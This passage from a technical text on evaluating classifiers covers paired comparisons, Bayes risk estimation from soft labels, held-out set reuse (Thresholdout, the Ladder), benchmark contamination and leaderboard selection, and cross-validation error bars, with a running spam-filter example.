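Pairing also helps when the team compares two classifiers it has trained. Suppose it trained a second classifier r from the same class on the same 8,000 emails. On the held-out emails, h makes 100 mistakes and r makes 80. Both are wrong on 70 emails, so h alone is wrong on 30 and r alone on 10.

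If the team treated the two error rates as independent, the standard error of the 1-point difference would be 0.66 points. The 95% normal interval would run from −0.3 to 2.3 points, which would not show which classifier is better. But the difference in loss is zero on the 1,960 emails where both are right or both are wrong. The paired differences give a standard error of 0.32 points and an interval from 0.4 to 1.6 points. Without pairing, the team would need about 4.3 times as many emails for the same precision. An exact test also supports a difference. If the classifiers were equally good, there would be only about a 0.1% chance that h was the wrong one on 30 or more of the 40 emails where exactly one classifier is wrong.

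Since g is at least as good as r, the excess risk of h is at least R(h) − R(r). The rival therefore gives the team a lower bound on excess risk of about 0.4 points at 97.5% confidence, compared with the upper bound of 4.57. This lower bound requires that the team picked the rival without looking at the held-out results.

The same effect explains why excess risk can shrink much faster than the usual margins suggest. When a sample average is used to estimate a normal mean, its squared loss on a new draw fluctuates just as much however large the training sample is. But the difference between that loss and the loss of the true mean fluctuates less as the two predictions converge. Wu and colleagues put each fluctuation into the same bound on the expected generalization gap. For a variance of 1 and n = 8,000, the bound is 0.0158 using the loss and 0.00035 using the difference, while the true gap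 is 0.00025. The smaller number also bounds the expected excess risk, because the sample average never has a higher training error than the true mean. In most problems, however, the best model is unknown, so the analyst has to assume how little the difference fluctuates.

### Why ordinary labels cannot bound the Bayes risk

The best model in the class may itself be poor, so the team might prefer to compare h with the Bayes classifier. Some estimates of the Bayes risk converge to the right value. One is the held-out error of a learning method whose risk approaches the Bayes risk on every distribution as data accumulate, but no one can say how much data is enough for an accurate estimate.

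Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* that no estimator of the Bayes error has a guaranteed rate of convergence over all distributions. For any sequence of estimates, one for each sample size, and any sequence of positive numbers aₙ that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the expected error of the estimate is at least aₙ for infinitely many n.

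A simpler argument for a single sample size shows the problem. Suppose there are a billion equally likely kinds of email. In one world, a single coin toss per kind sets the label for every email of that kind, so the input determines the label and the Bayes risk is zero. In another, each email's label is set by its own coin toss, so the Bayes risk is 50%. The chance that 10,000 emails include two of the same kind is below 5%. Without such a repeat, the labels look like 10,000 independent coin tosses in both worlds.

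A valid 95% lower bound on the Bayes risk must equal zero in at least 95% of samples from the first world. It must then also equal zero in at least 90% of samples from the second world, where the Bayes risk is 50%. So when inputs almost never repeat, a lower bound that is valid for all distributions can't be much use for any of them. Upper bounds are still easy to get, because the risk of any classifier is an upper bound on the Bayes risk.

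In *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) extended the result to numerical prediction and studied an assumption under which it does not apply. They assumed that the best prediction changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs (a Lipschitz condition). Two examples with nearly the same input then have nearly the same best prediction, so the difference between their outcomes is almost entirely noise. They paired each example with a near neighbour and estimated the lowest possible risk as half the average squared difference between the paired outcomes.

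With up to four input features, the error of the better of their two estimates falls at the usual rate of 1/√n. With d ≥ 5 features, the guaranteed bound on that error falls only as n^(−2/d). Halving the bound takes 32 times as much data for ten features and about 10¹⁵ times as much for 100. The guarantee also depends on the fixed multiple, which the team would have to know in advance. In simulations in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation* (2025), getting a 95% range narrower than 5 points took at least 1,000 examples per class, and 2,500 with only four features.

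### Several labels per example

Having two people independently label the same email distinguishes the two cases in the billion-kinds example, because they always agree if the labels are fixed and disagree half the time if each label is a fresh coin toss.

If η(x) is the probability that email x gets the label "spam", the Bayes classifier is wrong on x with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). The Bayes risk is the average of this quantity over emails. Ishida and colleagues (2023), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed estimating the Bayes risk directly from "soft labels", the values of η for a sample of inputs. Each term in the average lies between 0 and 1/2, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a two-sided margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)). At 95% confidence this is 1.5 percentage points for 2,000 emails and 0.7 for 10,000. The margin does not depend on the number of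 features, and the calculation does not use the emails, which helps when they are private. Jeong, Cardone and Dytso (2023) extended the approach to more than two classes.

True soft labels are almost never available, so Ishida and colleagues also considered replacing η with the share of m people who chose "spam". *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed that the resulting estimate is, on average, no higher than the best achievable risk. The estimate is always zero with one label per email, and with two it is half the rate at which the labels disagree. Two labels for an email disagree with probability 2η(1 − η), and half of this, η(1 − η), is never more than min(η, 1 − η).

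An estimate that is too low on average can be used to bound the Bayes risk from below. Suppose two people label each of the 2,000 held-out emails and disagree on 120. The exact lower bound on their rate of disagreement is 5.0% at 97.5% confidence, so the Bayes risk is at least half that, 2.5%. The upper bound on the classifier's risk is 6.05%, so its excess risk over the Bayes classifier is at most 3.55 percentage points. This holds for any number of features and any class that h came from, even one that can fit the training data perfectly.

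A third label does not raise this estimate on average. With three labels per email, the estimate is one third of the share of emails whose labels are not unanimous, which also averages η(1 − η). *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) compares estimators on GoEmotions, which has 57,828 texts, most with about three annotators each. The estimator of Ishida and colleagues and a calibrated version from Ushio and colleagues both agreed with 2.74%, the lower end of the paper's own range for the best achievable error.

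More labels reduce the bias quickly for clear cases and slowly for ambiguous ones. With 50 labels, the bias is at most 0.2 points for an email with η = 0.1, but about 5.6 points for one with η = 0.5. Ushio and colleagues used this to bound the total bias. They applied their bound to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with its ten classes merged into animals and vehicles. Its 10,000 test images have about 50 labels each. The earlier bound by Ishida and colleagues is 55.7 points on this data, which is vacuous, and the new one is 0.276 points. But the new bound assumes that the Bayes risk is at most 0.05%, the test error of a Vision Transformer (a type of neural network) on this task. Since the estimate is never negative, this assumption alone implies that it is at most 0.05 points too low, which is a tighter limit than the theorem's 0.276.

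The balanced error rate is useful when classes are very unequal, as they often are in spam filtering. If only 1% of emails are spam, a filter that never flags anything has an error rate of 1%. Its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates on spam and on other mail, is 50%. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) estimates the lowest possible balanced error rate from soft labels. With 10,000 emails, the 95% margin is 0.7 points if the true share of spam is known. If a share of about 1% has to be estimated from the same soft labels, the guaranteed margin is 63 points, which is too wide to rule anything out.

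### Label quality

All of this assumes that the extra labels come from the same process as the labels the classifier has to predict, which is not true for CIFAR-10. Its images came from web searches for the class names. They were then shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and people filtered out the mislabelled ones. The soft labels come from CIFAR-10H, whose annotators saw only the shrunken images. This made the annotators less certain, so their labels reflect the difficulty of a harder task. As a result, the estimated Bayes risk is higher than the Vision Transformer's 0.05% test error.

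Ishida and colleagues had suggested that such networks may have reached the Bayes risk on benchmark datasets, or may soon reach it. They also proposed using the estimate to detect overfitting to a test set, since no model should beat the Bayes risk. On CIFAR-10, the mismatch between the labels is enough to explain why the networks appear to beat it. Because of the same mismatch, a team that uses the raw estimate as a lower bound on the Bayes risk could report an excess risk that is too low. The same error occurs in the spam example if the two annotators disagree more than the original labellers would have. If the annotators share mistakes or copy each other, they disagree less, and the lower bound is looser but still true.

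Ushio and colleagues show that calibrating the soft labels, so that 80% of emails with a soft label of 0.8 are spam, is not enough to make the estimate accurate. If half of all emails are spam and the input always determines the label, a soft label of 0.5 for every email is perfectly calibrated, but the estimate is 50% and the Bayes risk is zero. More generally, the average of min(c, 1 − c) over calibrated soft labels c is the risk of the classifier that predicts spam when c is above 0.5, so the expected estimate is never below the Bayes risk. Calibrated confidence scores from a language model therefore give an upper bound on the Bayes risk, but an upper bound on excess risk requires a lower bound on the Bayes risk.

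Ushio and colleagues assume that the soft labels are distorted but in the right order, so that an email with a higher soft label is more likely to be spam. They then use isotonic regression, which fits the best nondecreasing curve from soft labels to probabilities, with one ordinary label per example. Under this assumption, the error of the estimate is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/3), so halving the bound on the error takes eight times as much data. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so it does not give the team a number to subtract. In simulations without further noise, the estimates stayed close to the truth as long as fewer than 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order. They were somewhat less accurate when each soft label was an average of 50 votes.

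Isotonic regression brought the estimates down to plausible values on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The true Bayes risk of both datasets is unknown, so Ushio and colleagues checked the method with FeeBee, a test that adds known amounts of label noise. If a share ρ of binary labels is replaced by coin tosses, the Bayes risk becomes ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)R\*. Since R\* lies between zero and the error rate of a good classifier, this gives a range for the new Bayes risk, and the score is the estimates' average distance from that range. Isotonic regression scored 0.31 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on Fashion-MNIST, while beta calibration scored 2.4 and 8.8. But 0.31 points is six times the Vision Transformer's test error. And with no noise added, any estimate between zero and that test error gets a perfect score, so FeeBee cannot show whether the network has any excess risk.

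## Using the same held-out set many times

Many teams train several candidates, score them all on the same held-out set and keep the best, which invalidates a bound like the spam classifier's 5.9%. Some also use the scores to decide what to train next, which weakens the guarantee much more.

### Picking the best of several models

Suppose the team trains 100 classifiers on the 8,000 training emails, each with a true risk of exactly 5%. They average 100 mistakes on the 2,000 held-out emails, but some make fewer by luck. If their mistakes are independent, the best one makes about 76, an error rate of 3.8%. The ordinary 95% upper bound, which treats the best classifier as the only candidate, is then 4.6%, below the true risk of 5%. In this example, the bound for the best classifier falls below its true risk about 99% of the time.

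If the team fixed its list of k models before scoring any of them, it can correct for this with the union bound by replacing δ with δ/k in each model's bound. With k = 100 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is then 4.4 points, compared with 2.7 for a single model. The exact binomial bound for a winner with 100 mistakes rises from 5.9% to 6.8%, and with 10,000 models it is still only 7.5%. For the lucky winner with 76 mistakes, the corrected bound is 5.4%, which holds.

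The team could instead choose the winner on 1,000 of the held-out emails and test it on the other 1,000. If the winner makes 50 mistakes in the test, its bound is 6.3% with no correction. At this error rate, splitting gives a tighter bound than the union bound once there are more than about six candidates. But a choice based on 1,000 emails is more likely to miss the best candidate, and Ram and colleagues count the resulting loss as a separate part of excess risk. For a series of benchmark rounds, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and, after each round, using that round's test set only for model selection.

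### When each model depends on earlier scores

If the team looks at one classifier's score before designing the next, which is called adaptive reuse, the list of models is no longer fixed in advance. The union bound still applies, but it must count every model the team might have built. A score on 2,000 emails can take 2,001 values, so a team with a fixed rule for what to try next has up to 2,001 possible second models, 2,001² third models and so on. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses this count. For 100 rounds, the margin is 43 points, ten times the margin for 100 models fixed in advance.

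A simple attack shows that adaptive reuse can make the held-out error badly misleading. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attacker who submits k classifiers that label every email by a coin toss, keeps those with a held-out error below 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each classifier kept is right on about 50.9% of the held-out emails, because the attacker selected it for agreeing with their labels. Combining these small advantages makes the vote more accurate on the held-out emails, but its true risk is still 50% because the classifiers have no advantage on new emails.

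The table gives the expected held-out error on 2,000 emails.

| Classifiers submitted | Best single classifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.2% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 46.4% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 45.7% | 10% |

When the number of submissions, k, is well below the number of held-out emails, m, the vote's held-out error is too low by about 0.23·√(k/m), so quadrupling the submissions doubles this bias. Picking the best single classifier instead creates a bias that grows only with √(ln k). Mania and colleagues point out that the attack resembles the common practice of combining selected models, so a team could do a milder version of it by accident.

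Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a competition with 12,000 test labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000. The attack works if the reported scores are accurate to within about 1/√m, where m is the number of labels used for the public score. Here that is about 1.6 percentage points. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which does not prevent the attack.

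### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed limiting what each answer reveals about the held-out set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the team and the held-out emails. The team sets a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B, and then submits classifiers one at a time. For each classifier, Thresholdout does the following:

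1. It computes the average loss on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than T plus some random noise, it returns the training error.
3. Otherwise, it returns the held-out error plus random noise, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
4. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

An answer in step 2 shows only that the two averages are close. The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means replacing any one held-out email would barely change the probability of any answer. So a classifier designed from these answers cannot depend much on the particular emails in the held-out set.

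Dwork and colleagues proved that, if the held-out set is large enough, then with high probability every answer is within a tolerance τ of the true risk until the budget runs out. The required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, and roughly with the square root of the budget. Their theorem leaves a constant unspecified. Even if that constant were 1, the tolerance for 100 queries on 2,000 emails at 95% confidence would be 6 points with a budget of one and 15 points with a budget of ten. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for much larger held-out sets. Models that memorize their training data can also use up the budget. With T at 4 points, a classifier with no training mistakes and a held-out error of 5% would usually use one unit.

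To test the method, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. No classifier can be right more than half the time on such data. The simulated analyst picked the features most correlated with the label in the training set and kept those whose correlation had the same sign and was large enough in the held-out set. A simple classifier built from 500 selected features scored over 63% on both sets and about 50% on fresh data. When the analyst used Thresholdout with T = 0.04 instead, the classifier no longer overfitted the held-out set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points.

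### The Ladder

A competition needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm relies on this fact. If a new submission beats the previous best score by more than a step size η, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old one.

The proof bounds the number of possible feedback histories. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the best score can improve by η or more only about 1/η times. The timing of these improvements and the new scores determine all the feedback, so k submissions have at most about (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) possible histories, far fewer than when every score is public. A union bound over these histories, with the best choice of η, gives an error of at most the cube root of ln(k)/m, up to constants and smaller terms.

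For 2,000 emails and 95% confidence, this bound is about 26 points for 100 submissions and 30 points for 10,000. Both figures are too large to help a team whose classifier has a 5% error rate, but they are smaller than the bound for unrestricted feedback, which is 43 points for 100 submissions and vacuous for 10,000. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(ln(k)/m), even for models fixed in advance.

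For practical use, they recommend a version that sets its own step size. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the paired difference between them. They call this test a heuristic because it ignores both adaptivity and the number of tests. Under the voting attack on 4,000 labels, it showed no more bias than picking the best of k random classifiers would cause. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it changed the top ten only slightly. But a participant with several accounts can get more feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

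### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same public test sets for almost a decade. To measure the effect, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

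With 10,000 new ImageNet images, random sampling explains only about 1 point of such a drop in accuracy. The rest could come from adaptive reuse of the old images or from a difference between the old and new distributions. If adaptive reuse were the main cause, later models should lose more, since researchers had more time to tune them to the old test set. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to an improvement of 1.69 points on the new set for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 points for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

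This is good evidence that the progress was real, but it does not rule out all overfitting. Recht and colleagues note that adaptive reuse could have lowered every model's new accuracy by a similar amount. Harder images alone can also produce a slope above 1, because the accuracy of a model that was close to 100% on the old images tends to drop less, and this could hide a small effect of reuse.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the new images were chosen. Recht and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each image showed its supposed class, and matched the new images to the old ones by the share who said yes. When they instead took the images with the highest shares, average accuracy was 2 percentage points higher than on the original set.

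Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to this matching step. Each share came from only about ten workers, so some ambiguous images got high shares by luck. The candidate pool contained more ambiguous images than the original dataset, so more images with inflated shares ended up in the new test set. This is the same selection bias that makes a winning classifier's score too good. With 40 new workers per image, the average share was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

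Kaggle competitions avoid most of this difficulty. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random, shows scores on the public part during the competition and ranks the entrants on the private part at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within 2 points in either direction in all but five. One of those five had a non-random split, and the others had very small test sets or data from only seven people.

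One speech-recognition competition scored 24,263 submissions on 3,171 public examples, not many more than the team's 2,000 emails. Among the top tenth of submissions, accuracy was about a percentage point higher on the private examples, whereas overfitting would have made it lower. Roelofs and colleagues found signs of mild overfitting in other competitions, typically of less than a point. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. An ordinary team may overfit more than Kaggle entrants do, because Kaggle limits how often people can submit and entrants know that the private score decides who wins.

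### Why the overfitting was mild

One explanation is that researchers behave like the Ladder, checking only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt suggest that an analyst who does this learns little else about the test set.

Mania and colleagues found that similarity between models also reduces the bias from reusing a test set, because similar models tend to be lucky on the same images. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Under the ordinary union bound, about 257,000 fixed models with 75.6% accuracy can be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with scores within 1 point of their true accuracy. Accounting for pairwise similarity raises this number about fourfold. If some images are easy for every model and mistakes on the rest are independent,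 it rises to about 100 million. These numbers do not guarantee that adaptive reuse is safe, because they apply to models fixed in advance, and adaptive choice can create far more possible models.

Having more classes also helps protect a reused test set. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that, for an attacker who knows nothing about the labels, the number of queries needed for a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet also used a good model's predictions to narrow down the possible labels, yet it gained only about 3 points from 5,000 queries. On a two-class test of the same size, the voting attack would gain about 7 points without using a model's predictions. Spam filtering has only two classes, so the team lacks this protection.

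### Selective submission to leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by letting users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many private variants and publish only the best score. They identified 27 variants from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many variants were tested. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting private tests to, for example, three variants at a time. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

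They also found that access to data was unequal. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in training from 0% to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test set, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain may be a real reduction in risk on the kind of questions Arena users ask, but the score is misleading when readers take it as a measure of general ability.

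### Test items in the training data

A more direct failure is contamination, in which test questions or answers enter the training data. The model then depends on the test set before any testing, and no correction for the number of models tested restores the guarantee. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable because developers train language models on text from the web. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) collects earlier audits, including one in which GPT-3's developers flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as potentially contaminated.

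*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for test items that models could reproduce word for word. The experimenters gave four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, several solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out its question and reference answer in full, and neither was in the input. Marking all leaked items wrong lowered the average score of Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base across 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6%, and moved it from first to last of the four. Two of the others lost less than 2 points.

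The adjusted score does not estimate accuracy on new questions, because the model might have solved some leaked items without having seen them. The last column of the table gives ERNIE's accuracy on the items it did not reproduce, calculated from its published figures.

| Benchmark | Items leaked | Original score | Leaked items marked wrong | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
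| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the other items, either because it can solve such problems or because it had memorized those items too, without reproducing them exactly. Only testing it on new questions can distinguish between these explanations.

Models given further training also show signs of contamination. In a replication of an earlier study, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested whether agents mention grading rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. An automatic judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. On 89 programming tasks, small changes to the requirements or starting code lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are weaker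 evidence of contamination because the changes may also have made the tasks harder, as happened with the new ImageNet images.

### Fresh and private tests

Freshly written tests avoid old leaks, but they need checking too. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests how well models predict newly published text, warns that a recent publication date does not guarantee a clean test set. New pages can, for instance, repeat old text. The paper also cites evidence that inflated scores do not always change the ranking of models. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used questions that their author had kept off the public web until publication, and checked for remaining contamination by comparing models whose training data ended at different dates.

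Another option is to keep the test private permanently. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, does this and publishes only scores and sample questions, which makes its results harder for others to reproduce. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the tester has to send the questions there, so they are not fully secret. Some researchers therefore ask developers to guarantee that they will not train on the questions. Even with that guarantee, a private test is still open to the voting attack if it returns exact scores for unlimited submissions.

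## Cross-validation and retraining on all the data

The spam team could use cross-validation, which uses every email for both training and testing, instead of permanently holding out 2,000 emails. Many teams also retrain on all their data after testing. Both practices change which risk the resulting estimate refers to.

### Model risk and algorithm risk

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish model risk, which is the R(h) of one fitted model, from algorithm risk, which is the average of R(h) over all possible training sets of a given size. Researchers often treat the two as the same. A team that wants to deploy a spam filter needs to know its model risk. A researcher who claims that a new learning method beats an old one is making a claim about algorithm risk, even if the evidence is a held-out test of one model from each method.

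Suppose an algorithm trained on 8,000 emails produces a classifier with a 2% risk for nine training sets in ten, and one with a 32% risk for the tenth. Its algorithm risk, the average over training sets, is 5%, although no classifier it produces has that risk. The team can easily tell which kind of classifier it has by testing it on 2,000 held-out emails. But a single training run gives the team very little information about how often the algorithm produces the other kind.

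### What k-fold cross-validation estimates

In k-fold cross-validation, the team divides its data at random into k equal parts, called folds. It trains k models, leaving out a different fold each time, tests each model on the fold left out, and averages the k error rates. With five folds and 10,000 emails, the team trains each model on 8,000 emails and tests it on the other 2,000. If the five models make 100, 96, 108, 91 and 105 mistakes, the estimated error rate is 500 in 10,000, or 5%.

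Each email is used once for testing, but no single classifier is tested on all 10,000. The estimate's average over possible datasets equals the algorithm risk for training sets of 8,000. This is usually a little higher than the algorithm risk for 10,000, since most learners improve with more data. The difference can persist in large samples. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2022), in *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*, constructed cases in which the error of the k-fold estimate does not shrink to zero, even though the learned model changes little when one training example changes. They recommend a bias-corrected version.

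The team would prefer an estimate that follows the risk of its own final model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, proved that in one standard setting cross-validation does not do this at all. The labels are a linear function of the inputs plus independent normal noise, the learner fits them by least squares, and the loss is the squared error. The argument has three steps:

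1. Adding a linear function of the inputs to all the labels shifts every fitted model by the same function, so no cross-validation error changes. The estimate therefore depends only on the residuals, the differences between the labels and the predictions of the model fitted to all the data.
2. The risk of that model depends only on its coefficients.
3. For given inputs, the residuals and the coefficients of a least-squares fit are independent under normal noise. So the estimate is independent of the model's risk.

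If we drew new labels for the same inputs, cross-validation on the new dataset would estimate the risk of the model trained on the original labels just as accurately as cross-validation on the original dataset.

In this setting, a model's risk is the noise variance plus its excess risk over the best possible predictor, so all the variation that cross-validation misses is in the excess risk. With 100 examples, 20 independent standard normal features and a noise variance of 1, the excess risk averages 0.25. For fixed inputs, it varies across sets of labels with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and cross-validation does not indicate whether a particular fit is better or worse than average.

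With 10,000 examples and the same 20 features, this standard deviation falls to about 0.0006, while the standard error of the cross-validation estimate is about 0.014. The choice of target then hardly matters, although the average excess risk of 0.002 is also too small to detect. The choice matters when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. Bates and colleagues proved that in that case, the correlation between the estimate and the model's risk tends to zero even when the inputs vary too. Their proofs cover only least squares. In simulations with logistic regression, the correlation was small but positive, and with regularization the estimate was weakly correlated with the model's risk.

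The same result applies to a single held-out set if the team refits the model on all the data afterwards.

### Error bars for cross-validation

The usual error bar is the standard deviation of the 10,000 losses divided by √10,000, which assumes the losses are independent. Bates and colleagues checked how often 90% intervals built from this error bar miss the risk of the model fitted to all the data. They compared these intervals with those from their own method, nested cross-validation, and those from holding out 20% of the data and then refitting. An accurate method would miss 10% of the time.

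| Simulated data | Ordinary cross-validation | Nested cross-validation | Hold out 20%, then refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 100 examples, 20 features, Bayes risk 33% | 18% | 8% | 13% |
| Classification, 100 examples, 20 features, Bayes risk 23% | 14% | 5% | 20% |
| Classification, 90 examples, 1,000 independent features | 28% | 13% | 16% |
| Classification, 90 examples, 1,000 correlated features | 30% | 13% | 19% |
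| Regression, 50 examples, 500 features | 22% | 12% | 22% |
| Regression, 100 examples, 500 features | 27% | 5% | 15% |

The held-out sets contained only 10 to 20 examples, which explains much of the poor performance in the last column. The intervals from these sets were more than twice as wide as those from ordinary cross-validation, while the nested intervals were 1.2 to 1.9 times as wide. For least squares with 20 features, ordinary cross-validation had poor coverage with fewer than about 400 examples.

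The losses are dependent because each email helps to train the models that the other folds test. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed that three numbers determine the variance of the estimate. With n examples in folds of size m,

variance = σ²/n + ω·(m − 1)/n + γ·(n − m)/n

Here σ² is the variance of a single loss, ω is the covariance of two losses in the same fold, which come from the same model, and γ is the covariance of two losses in different folds. The usual error bar includes only the σ²/n term. For the team's five folds, the other two terms are about 0.2ω and 0.8γ. If both covariances were one ten-thousandth of σ², the true variance would be twice the usual estimate.

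Such small covariances are hard to detect. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula applied to the losses of one cross-validation run gives the right variance on average for every distribution. Such a formula would have to be a weighted sum of products of two losses. If μ is the mean loss, the expected product is σ² + μ² for a loss with itself, ω + μ² for two losses in the same fold and γ + μ² for two in different folds. To match the variance, the total weights on these products must be 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n. These weights add up to 1, so the expected result is too large by μ², and removing the μ² would require weights that add up to 0.

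One run of cross-validation gives a single draw of the overall average, which is not enough to estimate the variance of that average. Shuffling the same emails into new folds doesn't help, because the new run is not independent of the old one. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only a single run, and that the variance is easy to estimate from independent replications of the whole procedure. But a team with only one dataset cannot run these replications, because each one needs newly drawn data.

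The missing terms can be large. In experiments by Bengio and Grandvalet with 30 features and 5% outliers, the covariance between folds contributed about as much as σ², even with 20 examples per fitted parameter.

Nested cross-validation gets around the theorem by training more models. It holds out one fold, runs cross-validation on the remaining data, and also trains a single model on all of that remaining data. The squared difference between the cross-validation estimate and the model's error on the held-out fold reflects both the estimate's error and the fold's sampling noise. The noise is easy to estimate because the test is independent, so the method subtracts it. Averaging over many splits gives an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error of cross-validation on a slightly smaller dataset. With ten folds, each random division of the data takes about 100 model fits, and Bates and colleagues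 used 200 divisions. The resulting intervals still rely on a normal approximation and have no finite-sample guarantee.

### A guarantee for a random mixture

Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999), in *Beating the Hold-Out*, obtained a guarantee without assuming anything about how sensitive the learner is to its data. It applies if the team keeps all k models and picks one at random for each new email, instead of retraining. The risk of this mixture is exactly the average of the k models' risks.

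Each fold is a fair held-out test of its own model, so the error of the cross-validation estimate is the average of the errors of the k held-out estimates. For any a ≥ 1, the absolute value of an average, raised to the power a, is at most the average of the absolute values raised to that power. Since the k errors have the same distribution, the a-th absolute moment of the cross-validation error is no larger than that of the error from one held-out fold. For a > 1, it is strictly smaller if 2 < k < n, the learner ignores the order of the examples, the set of possible examples is finite, and the held-out estimate is not always perfect.

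The same argument, applied to exponentials, shows that Hoeffding's inequality holds as if the test set had n/k examples. For five folds, the 95% margin is 2.7 points, the same as for one held-out set of 2,000 examples. For ten folds, it grows to 3.9 points. For leave-one-out, where each fold is a single example, the bound is vacuous.

When the error rate is low, exact binomial bounds give the team a tighter bound for the mixture than Hoeffding's inequality does. If the team computes a 99% bound for each of the five models, all five bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, by the union bound, so their average bounds the mixture's error rate. With about 100 mistakes per fold, this average is about 6.25%, compared with 7.7% from Hoeffding's inequality, but it is still higher than the 5.9% for one classifier tested on one fold. Cross-validation usually gives a more accurate estimate than a single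 held-out set, but without further assumptions the team cannot prove a tighter bound from it.

Blum and colleagues give two examples in which the extra folds gain nothing:

- **Leave-one-out.** A learner predicts "positive" for everything if it has seen an even number of positive examples, and "negative" otherwise. Leaving out a positive example changes the count from even to odd or back, while leaving out a negative one does not. As a result, the learner is either right on every left-out example or wrong on every one. The estimate is 0% or 100%, but if half of all examples are positive, the true risk is 50%.
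- **Two folds.** The inputs are integers from a range with as many even as odd numbers, and the correct label is always 0. The learner predicts p for even numbers and 1 − p for odd ones, where p is the share of even numbers in its training data. Its risk is 50% whatever p is. Swapping the two folds leaves the measured error unchanged, so the second fold only repeats the result of the first.

These learners are artificial, but they show why no general theorem can guarantee more. Averaging reduces the error only if the folds' errors partly cancel.

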